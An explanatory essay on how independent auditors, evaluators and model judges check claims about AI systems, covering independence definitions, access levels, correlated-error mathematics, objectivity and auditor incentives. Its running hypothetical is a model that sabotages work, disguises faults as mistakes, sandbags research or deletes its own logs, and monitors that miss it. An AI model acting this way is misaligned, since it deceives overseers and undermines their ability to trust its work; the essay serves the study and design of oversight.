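# Independence of Auditors and Verifiers from the Developers of the AI Systems They Check

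## What independence means when an AI system is checked

AI developers make most of the public claims about what their models can do, what the models will refuse, and how well the safeguards work. Customers, insurers and governments rely on those claims but can seldom test them. Other industries have handled the same problem with independent checks, such as accountants auditing company books and separate engineering teams checking flight software. AI developers have begun to promise something similar. In September 2026, executives of six AI and chip companies signed a document that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The pledge is hard to judge without knowing what the auditor is supposed to be independent of.

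Suppose a developer claims that its model does not sabotage the work people assign to it. A model that writes much of a company's code could insert a fault that looks like an honest mistake, or it could deliberately underperform on a research task. Four parties check the claim. The developer's own safety team gives the model thousands of tasks and inspects the results. An evaluation firm runs similar tests under a contract with the developer. An academic tests the publicly sold version without asking permission. Finally, a model built by a rival company receives transcripts of the first model's work and flags the ones that look like sabotage.

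### Who checks whom

A verifier is any person, organisation or AI model that checks a claim about an AI system, so all four qualify. An auditor is an organisation that issues a conclusion for others to rely on. The evaluation firm becomes an auditor if it publishes a finding on sabotage. The rival's model is a model judge, an AI model that grades another model's outputs, and never becomes an auditor. The auditee is the developer whose system or practices are being examined. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true and "evaluation" for measuring the properties of a system or a company. An audit, as the paper uses the term, can include both.

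Verifiers also do different kinds of work. A researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, who posts as Buck on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence. An evaluation firm generates facts when it runs its own sabotage tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk. A reviewer in METR's position starts from facts that the developer produced, and may inherit any gaps in them.

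Audits are usually classified by party. In a draft of its auditing guideline, the international standards body ISO (2025) describes internal audits as first-party, an organisation's audits of its suppliers as second-party, and certification and similar audits as third-party. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) apply this scheme to audits of algorithms in *Outsider Oversight*. For an AI model, the developer's safety team carries out a first-party check, a bank that tests the model under its purchase contract carries out a second-party check, and an outside evaluation firm carries out a third-party check.

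Writers on AI define these classes differently. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) counts a check by a different team in the same company as second-party, which would move the safety team up a class. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) uses "external" for auditors the auditee hires and "third-party" for those it does not hire, such as regulators and journalists. Raji and colleagues describe nearly the reverse, in which a hired consultant may pass for a third party but fall short of "external" oversight because the auditee pays. The evaluation firm is therefore either external or third-party, but not both, depending on the paper. The terms "insider" and "outsider" avoid this confusion. An insider verifier is on the auditee's payroll, while an outsider verifier works for another organisation, whatever access it has.

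### Two older ideas of independence

Software engineers had to define independence for programs whose failure could kill people. The 2004 edition of IEEE 1012, a verification standard from the engineers' professional body, divides independence into three kinds (IEEE, 2005). IEEE (2025) has since published a newer edition.

Technical independence requires checkers who took no part in developing the software, who work out for themselves what problem it should solve, and who use their own test tools. They may share some tools with the developers, but must generally test those first, since a fault in a shared tool can hide the errors they are looking for. Managerial independence puts the work in a separate organisation. That organisation chooses what to examine, how and when, and reports its findings without the developers' approval. Financial independence means someone outside the development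 organisation controls the checkers' budget.

A checker can have one of these kinds of independence without another. The US National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a chapter of a review of Space Shuttle software, describes a safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center that was managerially independent of the Shuttle program because it reported to the centre's director instead. But the office was not financially independent, because part of its money for this work came from the program.

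IEEE grades five common arrangements on the three kinds:

| Form | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | An organisation separate from the developer | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate organisation that reports to the project's lead contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation working side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
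| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably not those who wrote the software | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff, working alongside the development team | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

The safety team in the example is an internal verifier or, if it sits with the people who train the model, an embedded one. IEEE warns that such a team can overlook an error because it shares the assumptions that led the developers to miss it. The evaluation firm is harder to classify. In the classical form the National Academies describe, the customer typically hires a contractor to do the checking. A large AI model usually has no single customer to do this, so the developer hires the evaluator, and financial independence is weak from the start.

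In AI, "embedded" has come to mean an outside verifier who works on the auditee's premises and in its systems, with nearly the access of an employee. Anthropic has announced such an arrangement, and OpenAI has said it wants one. IEEE's closest term for this is "integrated" independence. The verifier's funding and management stay separate from the developer's, but its technical independence is at risk because people who attend the same meetings every day come to see the problem in the same way. But the US Air Force told the National Academies that the farther its checkers were from the development team, the longer their findings took to reach it.

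Accountants defined independence with the people who must trust the audit in mind. US Securities and Exchange Commission rules require auditors to be independent of their clients "both in fact and in appearance" (SEC 2021; SEC, *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*, July 2026 copy). Independence in fact is a state of mind, the ability to judge impartially. An auditor lacks independence in appearance if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor could not judge impartially. IESBA, the accountants' international ethics board, likewise requires more than independence of mind.

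The second requirement has a better justification than public relations. Cook (1950), in a speech on the SEC's rules, argued that the influences on an accountant's judgment are most dangerous when the accountant does not notice them. An accountant of complete integrity can therefore lack independence and sincerely deny it. Since nobody can inspect a state of mind, regulators look at relationships. The SEC looks first at whether a relationship gives the auditor and client a mutual or conflicting interest, or has the auditor examine its own work, act as the client's management or employee, or advocate for the client. An evaluation firm that had helped design a developer's defences against sabotage would be examining its own work if it then evaluated them.

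METR's disclosures show how an evaluator can appear to lack independence even when it is not paid a fee. According to NPR, METR takes no payment from AI companies apart from free use of their products, and it controls its own research methods. But METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free computing give it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. It has also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on the project in question have close personal relationships with such staff. These facts do not show that METR's judgment was biased, but a reasonable observer would want to know them before relying on that judgment.

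### Three properties behind one word

The engineers' and accountants' schemes overlap, but neither quite isolates what matters when one AI model judges another, so three properties need separate names. Organisational independence is freedom from the auditee's money, management and career rewards, and it covers IEEE's managerial and financial independence. Technical independence is the use of methods, tools, data and models that the auditee did not supply or shape. Error correlation is the degree to which two verifiers, or a verifier and the system it checks, err on the same cases.

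Suppose the safety team misses ten of a hundred sabotaged transcripts. A second verifier that also misses ten is valuable if it misses different ones, but catches nothing new if it misses the same ten. Organisational and technical independence concern who backs the verifier and how it works, while error correlation is a property of the results and can't be determined from a contract.

A checker can have any of the three kinds of independence without the others. If the academic downloads the developer's published sabotage tests and runs them unchanged, the check is organisationally independent but technically dependent, because the tests leave out any kind of sabotage the developer didn't think of. The evaluation firm may be technically independent, writing its own tests and building its own tools, but still depend on the developer's fees and hope for another contract next year.

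Low error correlation can turn up where both kinds of independence are missing. Imagine that one member of the safety team ignores the tests and studies the model's internal workings with software the company wrote. She is an employee using her employer's tools, but her method is so unlike her colleagues' that she may catch exactly what they miss. (Different mistakes are not enough, of course. A verifier that flagged transcripts by tossing a coin would make errors unrelated to anyone's and be useless.)

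The rival's model is the hardest of the four to assess. A separate company built it, and the auditee does not pay that company's staff. But both companies may have trained their models on much of the same public text, and if one model mistakes a subtle fault in a program for ordinary code, the other may too. Whether model judges share such blind spots is an empirical question. Independence also depends on who operates the judge. If the developer's safety team picks the transcripts and writes the grading instructions, the check is still largely the developer's own. If the rival company runs the check, it is independent of the auditee but not impartial, because it has an interest in finding fault.

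### What a verifier can see

Independence is of little use to a verifier who cannot examine the evidence. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to a model into three grades. With black-box access, a verifier can send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words or some of its activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. White-box access is full access, including all the activations, the gradients (which show how a small change in each of the model's parameters would alter its output) and the ability to fine-tune the model, or train it further.

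The differences are large for the sabotage claim. The academic has black-box access to the public product. Charnock and colleagues point out that guardrails on such a product can hide what the underlying model can do, and that usage limits can keep samples too small for reliable statistics. A contracted evaluator with black-box access before release may get a version without those guardrails, but still sees only behaviour and could easily miss a model that sabotaged one task in a hundred thousand. A verifier with white-box access could also fine-tune the model to find out how readily sabotage emerges, or search its activations for signs that distinguish deliberate faults from accidental ones.

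Access to a model does not show auditors what the company knows about it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to see incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes, decision logs and records of computing use, and to interview staff. If the developer's engineers had already caught the model tampering with an internal project, auditors would find the evidence in those records and interviews. A developer may also run some models only inside the company, and an outsider with public access cannot test those.

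Charnock and colleagues treat access to a model, information about it and time to test it separately, because a developer can provide plenty of one and little of another. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release but received four. SecureBio follows a voluntary standard, AEF-1, which states that 20 or more are often necessary. Developers have reasons to hold back, since deep access can expose trade secrets and weaknesses in safeguards, and an evaluator who works for several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think that controlled interfaces, legal agreements and on-site document rooms can probably contain these risks.

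Access also changes how much readers must take on trust. Anyone can try to repeat the academic's experiment, but an auditor who has read confidential logs may be able to publish only a conclusion, so readers cannot retrace the steps that led to it. Buck calls this "evidence-laundering", though not as an accusation. When more of the evidence is private, readers have to rely more on the independence of whoever saw it.

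### Dependence and access together

Verifiers can now be placed on two scales, how much they depend on the auditee and how much they can see:

| Verifier | Dependence on the auditee | Usual access |
|---|---|---|
| Insider | High: salary, promotion and management | Potentially everything, within company permissions |
| Embedded evaluator | Substantial: permission to stay, daily contact, often a contract | Close to an employee's |
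| Contracted outsider | Substantial: the fee and the prospect of more work | Whatever the contract grants, often black-box for a few days |
| Government body | Low for money; higher where it needs the company's consent | From a short voluntary test to a full inspection under legal powers |
| Uninvited outsider | Little or none | The public product and published documents |

People with more access to an AI system tend to be less independent of its developer, because the developer usually decides who gets access. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit teams not independent enough to give credible assurance on their own, and acknowledge that outside assessors often lack the access they need to judge risk properly. Their proposal for frontier AI auditing, which has four levels of assurance, is meant to provide both independence and access.

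This pattern is not inevitable, though. *Pragmatic auditing* treats an auditor's relation to the auditee and its access as separate dimensions, and gives the example of a certification body with authority to see internal information. Raji and colleagues surveyed audit systems in other industries and found that all of them provided some access to confidential material, such as through a right to enter a facility and inspect its records. A government body with powers like these can see a great deal while remaining independent of the auditee. Without them, it must rely on the developer to grant access. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues.

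These definitions leave open whether a verifier that a separate organisation built or runs avoids the errors of the system it checks, how insiders and outsiders differ in what they can find and what they can say about it, and when the evidence of either counts as objective. The later sections cover the evidence by type, starting with theory, followed by experiments on software, AI models and people, then the records of older inspection regimes, investigations inside AI companies, and the contracts, standards and laws of 2025 and 2026.

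## The mathematics of shared error: what a second verifier adds

Suppose an outside firm reads the same transcripts as the safety team above, and each misses ten of every hundred sabotaged ones. Either verifier can stop a transcript, so sabotage escapes only when both miss it. If their errors are unrelated, the firm will on average catch nine of the team's ten misses, and one sabotaged transcript in a hundred will escape. If the firm misses the same ten as the team, all ten will escape. Most pairs of verifiers fall between these two cases, depending on how strongly their errors are correlated.

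### The joint miss rate

Each verifier scores 1 for a sabotaged transcript it misses and 0 for one it catches, so its average score is its miss rate, p. The product of the two verifiers' scores for a transcript is 1 only when both missed it, so the average of these products is the joint miss rate.

A standard result in statistics splits the average of a product into two parts: the product of the two averages (here p × p) and the covariance, which measures how far the two scores rise and fall together. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, use this split for two programs that may fail on the same input. Covariance is easier to read once it is turned into a correlation, r, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. To get r, divide the covariance by the two standard deviations. A score that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has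 a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so for two verifiers with the same miss rate the covariance is r × p(1 − p). That gives:

joint miss rate = p² + r × p(1 − p)

When p is 0.1, this comes to 0.01 + 0.09r:

| Error correlation (r) | Both verifiers miss | Share of the first verifier's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

The last column equals (1 − p)(1 − r). A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the second verifier's contribution, whatever miss rate the two share. A developer that assumed independence and reported 1% would understate the risk by a factor of more than five.

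The same formula applies to a verifier and the AI system it checks. Suppose a model writes faulty code in 10% of its tasks, and a model judge would overlook a fault in 10% of them. If the two kinds of error are independent, faulty code gets past the judge in 1% of tasks. If their correlation is 0.5, it gets past in 5.5%.

### Why separate verifiers miss the same cases

Software engineers met this problem when they tried to make critical programs safer by having separate teams write the same program and running the versions side by side. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that even teams that never communicate would make the same mistakes more often than the engineers had hoped.

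Their model starts from a population of programs that programmers might write to the same specification. Every input has a difficulty, which is the proportion of those programs that would fail on it. Now draw two programs at random. On an input with difficulty 0.3, each fails with probability 0.3 and both fail with probability 0.3 × 0.3, because neither team influenced the other. But nobody knows which input will come next, so the overall chance of a joint failure is the average of the squared difficulty across all inputs. That average equals the square of the average difficulty plus a second term:

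joint failure rate = p² + variance of difficulty

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Inputs nearly always differ in difficulty, so we should expect programs written by separate teams to fail together more often than if their failures were independent.

The same model applies to checking. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) uses it to describe people searching a single program for faults. The difficulty of each possible fault, for a given method of checking, is the chance that someone using that method will miss it.

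Suppose that 90% of sabotaged transcripts are obvious, and a verifier misses each of these with probability 0.02. The other 10% are subtle, and the verifier misses each of these with probability 0.82. Its overall miss rate is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82, or 10%. Two such verifiers, working separately, both miss a transcript with probability 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82², or 6.76%. That is nearly seven times the 1% expected if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors is 0.64, even though neither has seen the other's work.

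This is because a miss by the first verifier is evidence that the sabotage is subtle. A sabotaged transcript has a 10% chance of being one of the subtle ones before anyone checks it and an 82% chance after the first verifier misses it, so the second verifier will probably miss it too.

Adding more verifiers of the same kind reduces missed sabotage only slowly. Ten of them would together miss about 1.4% of it, which is still worse than two verifiers with independent errors. Majority voting does worse, because three model judges with these miss rates would reach the wrong verdict on 9.3% of sabotaged transcripts, against 10% for a single judge. For larger panels the rate rises back towards 10%, since most of their members get the subtle tenth wrong. Eckhardt and Lee describe the same effect, in which a bigger panel is more likely to reach a wrong majority on inputs that more than half the population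 gets wrong.

They also worked through an example with a made-up spread of difficulty that they thought was plausible, in which programs failed on average twice in 10,000 uses. A majority vote among five programs would bring the failure rate below one in a billion if they failed independently, but with shared difficulty it would take seventeen.

These results are averages over all the verifiers a process might produce, so a particular pair might miss the same transcripts or entirely different ones. Eckhardt and Lee also doubted that a single correlation figure could capture all of the dependence, since the chance of failing together varies from input to input. The r in the formula is enough for two verifiers, but it does not determine how often three or more will miss the same fault. Eckhardt and Lee's basic prediction did fit an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which separately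 written programs failed together far more often than they would have by chance.

### Verifiers that use different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both teams worked in the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the teams use different methods, so that an input could be hard for one and easy for the other. A fault that is nearly invisible to someone reading a transcript might, for example, be plain to someone searching the model's activations. Each method now has its own miss rate and its own pattern of difficulty, and the variance in the earlier equation becomes a covariance:

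joint miss rate = pA × pB + covariance of the two difficulties

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the faults that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the pair then does better than it would with independent errors.

To see how much better, suppose that each verifier still finds a tenth of the transcripts hard, but a different tenth. Now 80% of transcripts are easy for both and 20% are hard for exactly one of them. The joint miss rate is 0.8 × 0.02² + 0.2 × 0.82 × 0.02, or 0.36%. Both verifiers are exactly as accurate as before, and the pair now lets through about one nineteenth as much sabotage. Partial overlap gives results in between:

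| Share of one verifier's hard cases that are also hard for the other | Both miss |
|---|---|
| All | 6.76% |
| Half | 3.56% |
| A tenth (what chance alone would produce) | 1.00% |
| None | 0.36% |

Two programs do better than independence only if they fail together less often than chance would produce, which is a demanding condition. In their 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues could see no way to justify assuming it for a real system. They did think that two methods would nearly always differ somewhat, so a mixed pair should do better than a pair using one method, provided the individual programs were equally reliable. Using language models to write the programs hasn't changed these conclusions much. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) treats the models as a cheap new source of varied programs but finds that correlated failure remains a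 problem.

### When the less accurate verifier is the better addition

A developer with one good verifier may have to choose between adding a second that is about as accurate and works the same way, and adding one that is less accurate but works differently. Littlewood and colleagues' review shows that neither choice is always better. A very different method can be so much worse than the first that using the first method again would be better. But two mediocre methods that differ sharply can also beat any pair that includes the best one.

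The 2000 study includes an experiment in which psychologists trained university students to find faults in simulated railway signalling programs. Some students (the checkers) read the code, while others (the testers) ran it and watched what it did. Each of the two programs contained eight planted faults, taken from faults found at real signalling contractors. The analysis covered 27 checkers and 36 testers. The checkers did somewhat better on average, missing 42.6% of the faults compared with 48.3% for the testers.

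Who should join a checker? From the miss rates for each fault, Littlewood and colleagues calculated what different pairs would leave undetected:

| Pair | Faults left undetected | Prediction if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Two checkers | 24.4% | 18.1% |
| A checker and a tester | 18.9% | 20.6% |
| Two testers | 30.6% | 23.3% |

The less accurate tester is the better addition. Someone who compared only the individual miss rates and assumed independent errors would have picked a second checker, leaving about 5 to 6 more faults per hundred undetected.

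The two groups struggled with different faults. Checkers missed 70% of the faults involving labels that record which way trains may travel over a section of track, while testers missed 29%. The order reversed for the remaining faults, of which checkers missed 33% and testers 55%. The mixed pair had an advantage even without such a reversal. In one of the two programs, the faults that were hard for checkers were slightly more likely to be hard for testers too, yet the mixed pair still missed fewer faults than two checkers did (19.9% compared with 23.5%).

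The subjects were students, there were only sixteen faults, and the pairs were hypothetical. The calculation assumes that the members of a pair would not have influenced each other, but it shows that the ranking can reverse with realistic numbers. The study also proves more generally that if two uses of method A would improve a program as much as two uses of method B, one use of each is at least as good as two uses of either.

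A developer comparing second verifiers should count false alarms as well as the joint miss rate. A verifier that tosses a coin misses half of all sabotage, yet adding it to the safety team would bring the joint miss rate down to 5%, while adding a second team of the same kind would bring it down only to 6.76%. The coin is the better choice by this measure, but it would also raise a false alarm on half of the honest transcripts.

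### Where shared errors come from

The models so far assume that verifiers work in complete isolation, which few real ones do. *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* (Salako and Strigini, 2013) extends the earlier models to teams exposed to the same influences, such as a correction to the specification, a changed deadline or a common set of test cases. The extended equation keeps the covariance between the teams' difficulties and adds a term for the influences that reached both.

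Suppose a developer gives evaluators a written description of the tools its model can use. The description is equally likely to mention or omit a permission that lets the model delete its own logs. Evaluators who read about the permission miss sabotage that exploits it 10% of the time, and evaluators who don't read about it miss the sabotage 90% of the time, so each evaluator misses it half the time overall. If two evaluators receive the same description, the probability that both miss the sabotage is 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.9², or 41%. If they receive separate descriptions, each independently with the same chance of omitting the permission, the probability falls to 25%.

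Salako and Strigini prove that this kind of separation never makes matters worse, on average, for teams that use the same methods, as long as each team's own accuracy stays the same. For teams with different methods, the result also requires that the influence helps or hinders both together. The accuracy condition matters because an evaluator who avoids the developer's influence by refusing to read its description of the model would know less about the model and might miss more.

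Five sources of correlation seem most important for AI:

| Source | How it produces shared misses | Does a change of organisation remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Models that learned from the same text may find the same faults hard to recognise | Only the part that was private to the developer |
| Training methods | Similar training may leave models with similar habits of judgment | Only if the other organisation trains its model differently |
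| Published benchmarks | Verifiers that rely on the same test cases share whatever gaps those cases have | No, since anyone can use them |
| Information from the developer | An error or omission reaches everyone who relies on it | No, unless the verifier gathers its own |
| Professional assumptions | People with the same education and reading tend to look for the same problems | The company's habits go, but the profession's remain |

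The first two apply mainly to model judges. When judges from different vendors made the same mistakes, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) listed shared training, unstated grading conventions, and overly literal reading of the instructions as possible causes, but could not separate them. A new training run is also not enough to produce a different judge. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that two judges trained from one base model, with only the random seed changed, had more strongly correlated errors than different models had on average.

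Running two programs through the same tests can make both more reliable, but it also tends to remove the same faults from both and leave the same ones behind. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off between making each program better and keeping the programs different. A standard sabotage benchmark could have the same effect on verifiers. Each might get better at detecting the published kinds of sabotage while all of them remained weak on the rest, and their high scores would not reveal the shared weakness.

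People who have never been in contact can make the same errors because they share professional assumptions. Salako and Strigini give the example of separate organisations whose staff attended similar schools and used the same reference books, and so have the same "mental blind spots". *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) lists shared readings of an ambiguous specification and common professional practices among the causes of joint failure in separately written software. If "sabotage" is ambiguous, an insider and an outsider who learned the term from the same papers may leave out the same behaviour.

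### From separate organisations to separate errors

Expecting a verifier from a separate organisation to make separate errors requires two further assumptions. The first is that nothing that misled the developer's team also reached the verifier. The second is that the cases that are hard for the team are no harder for the verifier than other cases. A change of organisation can help make the first assumption true, but does little for the second.

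Even if the first assumption holds, the two verifiers may be in the position Eckhardt and Lee described. In that case, they both miss the same 6.76% of the sabotage instead of 1%, because they use similar methods even though they have never spoken. In practice the first assumption often fails as well, since an outside firm may rely on the developer's documentation, tests and choice of transcripts.

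The inference works best when the error comes from something private to the company. Suppose the developer's software for displaying transcripts has a bug that hides the last action in each one. Every member of the safety team who uses it will miss sabotage in that action. An outside firm with its own software will see the sabotage, but one that borrows the developer's software will miss it too. An outside firm would also escape pressure from the team's managers to overlook certain problems, though a firm that the developer pays has pressures of its own.

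The evidence so far is mixed on whether a rival developer's model, used as a judge, shares fewer errors with the model it checks. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), an auditor from a different model family shared no fewer errors with the judge, but *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found little overlap between the mistakes of leading models from three developers. The fact that a different company developed the judge is therefore weak evidence about r.

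The inference also fails in reverse. The employee who studies the model's internal workings could be a better second verifier than an outside firm that reads transcripts just as her colleagues do. A developer that wants fewer joint misses would do well to choose the method first and the employer second. (It may still need an outsider so that other people will believe the result.)

Salako and Strigini's models cannot give the correlation for a particular pair of verifiers, and Littlewood and colleagues conclude in their review that it has to be measured. One way is to plant a hundred known acts of sabotage, give them to both verifiers separately, and count how many get past both. If each verifier misses 10%, an independent pair would jointly miss about one, and a pair that finds the same tenth of the cases hard would jointly miss about seven. But the test can only include kinds of sabotage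 that somebody thought to plant. If neither the insider nor the outsider thinks of some kind of sabotage, both will miss it in practice, and the measured correlation will be too low.

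## When a verifier's evidence counts as objective

Most readers of an audit report cannot test the auditor by planting sabotage and counting how much goes undetected, so they have to judge the report by who did the work and how. Auditors often call the evidence "objective" to vouch for the work, which can mean either that other people can check the evidence or that whoever produced it had nothing to gain. A developer's safety team has a stake in the result even when it publishes a test that anyone can repeat. An outside firm may have no stake, but readers cannot check its work if it relied on confidential logs.

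### What the auditing standards require

ISO 9000, the international vocabulary for quality management, defines objective evidence as "data supporting the existence or verity of something". ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) repeats the definition and notes that such data can come from observation, measurement and testing. The definition doesn't restrict who collects the data, so a developer's log about its own model can qualify.

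The guidelines are stricter about audit evidence, which must be verifiable and relevant to the audit's criteria. The CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, has a similar rule. Its *GM 21.B.225(a) Objective evidence* requires a fact that is or can be documented, based on verifiable observations, measurements or tests. The information can come from interviews, manuals or equipment.

Neither definition specifies who must be able to verify the evidence. Anyone can rerun a published benchmark, but perhaps only the auditor and the auditee can check a confidential log. An audit could therefore meet both definitions even if its readers cannot verify any of the evidence.

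Independence is a separate requirement. ISO defines an audit as an independent process, and the 2018 edition of the guidelines described independence as the basis for objective conclusions but called for it only "wherever practicable". Another aim of the 2026 edition is for auditors working separately to reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances.

### What philosophers mean by "objective"

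Agreement between auditors is only one possible account of objectivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* sorts the main accounts into four groups: faithfulness to the facts, freedom from value judgments, freedom from personal bias, and the practices of a scientific community.

A customer mostly wants a verdict that is faithful to the facts, but can't use that standard to choose between two conflicting verdicts without already knowing which is true. An audit probably can't be free of value judgments, because the auditor has to decide how much suspicious behaviour justifies a failing verdict, and that depends on how much worse it is to miss a saboteur than to raise a false alarm. It is more useful to judge an audit by personal bias and community practices, because outsiders can at least look for signs of them.

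The philosopher Heather Douglas went further in separating the meanings. Douglas (2013), in *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, a paper first published in 2004, describes eight senses of the word, all of which people can check for in practice. Five of them bear directly on audits:

| Sense | What makes a result objective | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergent | Different methods lead to the same result | Reading transcripts and searching activations both point to sabotage | The methods may share a source of error |
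| Detached | The investigator does not let wishes replace evidence | An evaluator reports a failure that may cost it a client | Ordinary mistakes remain |
| Procedural | The result is the same whoever follows the procedure | A script scores a fixed set of tests | The rules may leave out relevant evidence |
| Concordant | Competent observers agree without discussion | Three reviewers separately label a transcript as sabotage | The reviewers may share a bias |
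| Interactive | The result survives argument among critics | Outside researchers challenge the scoring and the auditor replies | The critics may be too alike |

The other three senses cover results that people can use reliably as tools, reasoning without any values, and positions that balance competing values. Douglas argues that none of the eight senses reduces to another, and that evidence can be objective in one sense but not the others. For example, an automated benchmark is procedurally objective even if the developer picked it because its model was sure to pass.

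The interactive sense draws heavily on the philosopher Helen Longino, who argued in 1990 that a method of inquiry is objective to the degree that it allows criticism to change its results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists her four conditions. Critics must have recognised places to object, such as peer review, and must share some standards with the people they criticise. Criticism must eventually change what people do, and qualified practitioners must have equal intellectual authority.

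A confidential audit has trouble meeting most of Longino's conditions. Outside researchers can object to a published verdict on sabotage, but without the transcripts they have little evidence to support their objections. And if the developer listens only to evaluators under contract, qualified critics don't have equal authority. The conditions are also hard to apply because someone has to decide who counts as qualified. Douglas points out that a very demanding standard of competence makes the group less diverse, so its members may all share a bias that none of them notices. This seems a real danger in AI evaluation, where many experts have worked at the same few organisations.

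William Wimsatt, a philosopher of biology, emphasized methods instead. In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), he calls a result "robust" if it stays the same across independent ways of reaching it. His procedure has four steps: collect several independent methods, look for results they share, work out the conditions under which the agreement holds, and explain any disagreements. If a search of the model's activations suggests sabotage and a reading of its transcripts does not, an auditor who follows Wimsatt should find out why before giving a verdict.

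Wimsatt supports this with simple probability. An argument in which every step must be right gets weaker as it gets longer. Ten independent steps that are each 95% reliable will all be correct only about 60% of the time. Adding separate arguments for the same conclusion strengthens the case for it, just as verifiers with independent errors miss less together than alone. Many audit opinions are more like the long argument, since they rely on a series of assumptions, such as that the developer exported the right logs, that the logs were complete, and that the sample was typical. Wimsatt also warns of "illusory robustness", which arises when people wrongly assume that their methods are independent.

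### What a stake does to a "safe" verdict

A reader can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a verdict should change their mind. They multiply their initial odds that the system is safe by the likelihood ratio, which is how often safe systems get that verdict divided by how often unsafe ones do.

Suppose a reader thinks a system is 80% likely to be safe (odds of 4 to 1), and an honest auditor passes 95% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones. A safe system is then 9.5 times as likely to pass as an unsafe one. If the system passes, the odds rise to 38 to 1, and the reader should be 97.4% confident that it is safe.

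Now suppose the auditor wants to keep the developer as a client and passes unsafe systems 50% of the time. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.9, and a pass raises the reader's confidence only to 88.4%. The share of passing systems that are unsafe more than quadruples, from 2.6% with the honest auditor to 11.6% with the interested one.

The interested auditor need not be lying. It might stop looking a little early, or give the developer the benefit of each doubt. (The 50% is an invented figure, and experiments on paid auditors have tried to measure the real effect.)

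An auditor's verdict can also be more convincing when it goes against the auditor's own interest. Suppose the interested auditor is lenient, passing 99% of safe systems and 50% of unsafe ones. If it fails a system, the reader's confidence that the system is safe should drop from 80% to 7.4%. A failure from the honest auditor would lower it only to 18.2%. We should therefore take a developer seriously when it reports that its own model sabotaged work. A rival company has an interest in making the model look bad, so its praise is stronger evidence than its accusations.

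### Choosing the auditor, the report and the evidence

A developer can mislead readers with honest auditors' verdicts by choosing which ones to publish. Suppose each auditor passes 95% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones, so a pass from a single auditor has a likelihood ratio of 9.5 in favor of safety. The developer hires three such auditors, whose errors are independent, and publishes one pass if it gets any. A safe system is almost certain to get at least one pass. An unsafe system gets one with probability 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%, so the likelihood ratio of a published pass falls to about 3.7.

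| Honest auditors hired | Chance that an unsafe system gets a pass | Proper confidence after a published pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 97.4% |
| 3 | 27.1% | 93.7% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 86.0% |

The last column assumes that readers know how many auditors the developer hired. No auditor in this example did anything wrong, but readers who have heard of only one will be 97.4% confident however many the developer hired. If the developer had to publish all three reports, and one was a pass and two were failures, the correct confidence would be 10.5%.

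Suppressing reports does a different kind of damage when there is only one auditor. A published pass keeps its full value, because the developer could not have published it if the auditor had failed the system, but readers lose the warning that a published failure would have given them. If they know that an audit took place and no report appears, they can infer a failure and lower their confidence that the system is safe to 18.2%. If they know only that developers commission an audit half the time, whether or not the system is safe, their confidence should fall only to 68.9%, because there might have been no audit. A public register that listed audits before their results were known would let readers tell a suppressed report from an audit that never happened. Scientists preregister experiments partly to address a similar problem, that studies which find nothing often go unpublished.

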